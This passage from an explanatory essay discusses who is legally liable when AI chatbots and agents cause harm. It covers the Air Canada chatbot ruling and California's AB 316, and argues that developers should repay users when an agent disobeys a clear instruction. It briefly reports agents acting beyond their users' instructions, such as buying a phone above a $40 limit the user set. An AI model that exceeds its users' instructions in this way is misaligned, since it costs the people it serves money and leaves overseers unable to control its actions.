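A company that cannot blame a user might try to blame the AI system. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount on the fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

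The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analyses a bill to prohibit this defence. It cites Moffatt's case but found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Legislators wanted to rule it out before anyone succeeded with it. The State Assembly approved the final version of the bill 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

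California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence about how a system behaved. The Legislature amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can offer evidence that another person or company was at fault.

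Under AB 316, a company therefore cannot argue that only the AI was to blame, but it can still argue that the user was. The law also does not stop jurors from shifting blame from the AI to the victim or the user, as some did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. It applies to users as well as companies. If Robb had lived in California and the buyer had sued him, he could not have argued that Muse acted on its own, though he could have pointed to faults in Meta's design.

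An injured person still has to prove a claim under existing law, such as negligence. The SAFE AI Act's proposed liability for unintended actions would go further. It would suit third parties like the Philadelphia police, who never agreed to any terms and could not have supervised Claude. It would not obviously help the woman with the $400 phone, because she is the agent's user.

### The case for holding users responsible

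People are already responsible for what others do on their behalf. If an office manager orders the wrong desks, the employer generally has to pay the supplier, who could not have known what the employer had told the manager to buy. Employers are also generally liable when staff carelessly injure somebody at work, even if the employer had forbidden what they did. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law under which software can make a binding contract that nobody has reviewed, and Stripe's terms rely on that law. Without such rules, a shop would bear the cost of its customer's decision to use an agent.

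Users also know things the developer does not, such as their budget and whether they would be pleased with an expensive coat. If developers had to refund every purchase a customer claimed not to have wanted, some customers would lie.

These are good reasons to make the user pay the shop, but much weaker reasons to let the developer pay nothing, because the law on human agents also protects the person they act for. An office manager who exceeds his authority may have to compensate his employer. Software has no money, so the nearest equivalent to the office manager is the company that built and runs it. OpenAI's terms for Dots hold the user responsible for what the agent does, but include no promise of compensation if it disobeys. The comparison between the user and an employer is also limited, because an employer can train the office manager, but only the developer can retrain the agent.

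Under a fairer rule, the user would pay the shop, and the developer would repay the user if the agent had disobeyed a clear instruction. The developer of a hosted agent can keep a record of the instruction and the purchase, so it could catch most false claims. The woman who set a limit of $40 would get her money back from the developer if the shop refused to take the phone back. If she had asked only for "a nice case" and the agent had bought one for $90, she would pay for it herself.
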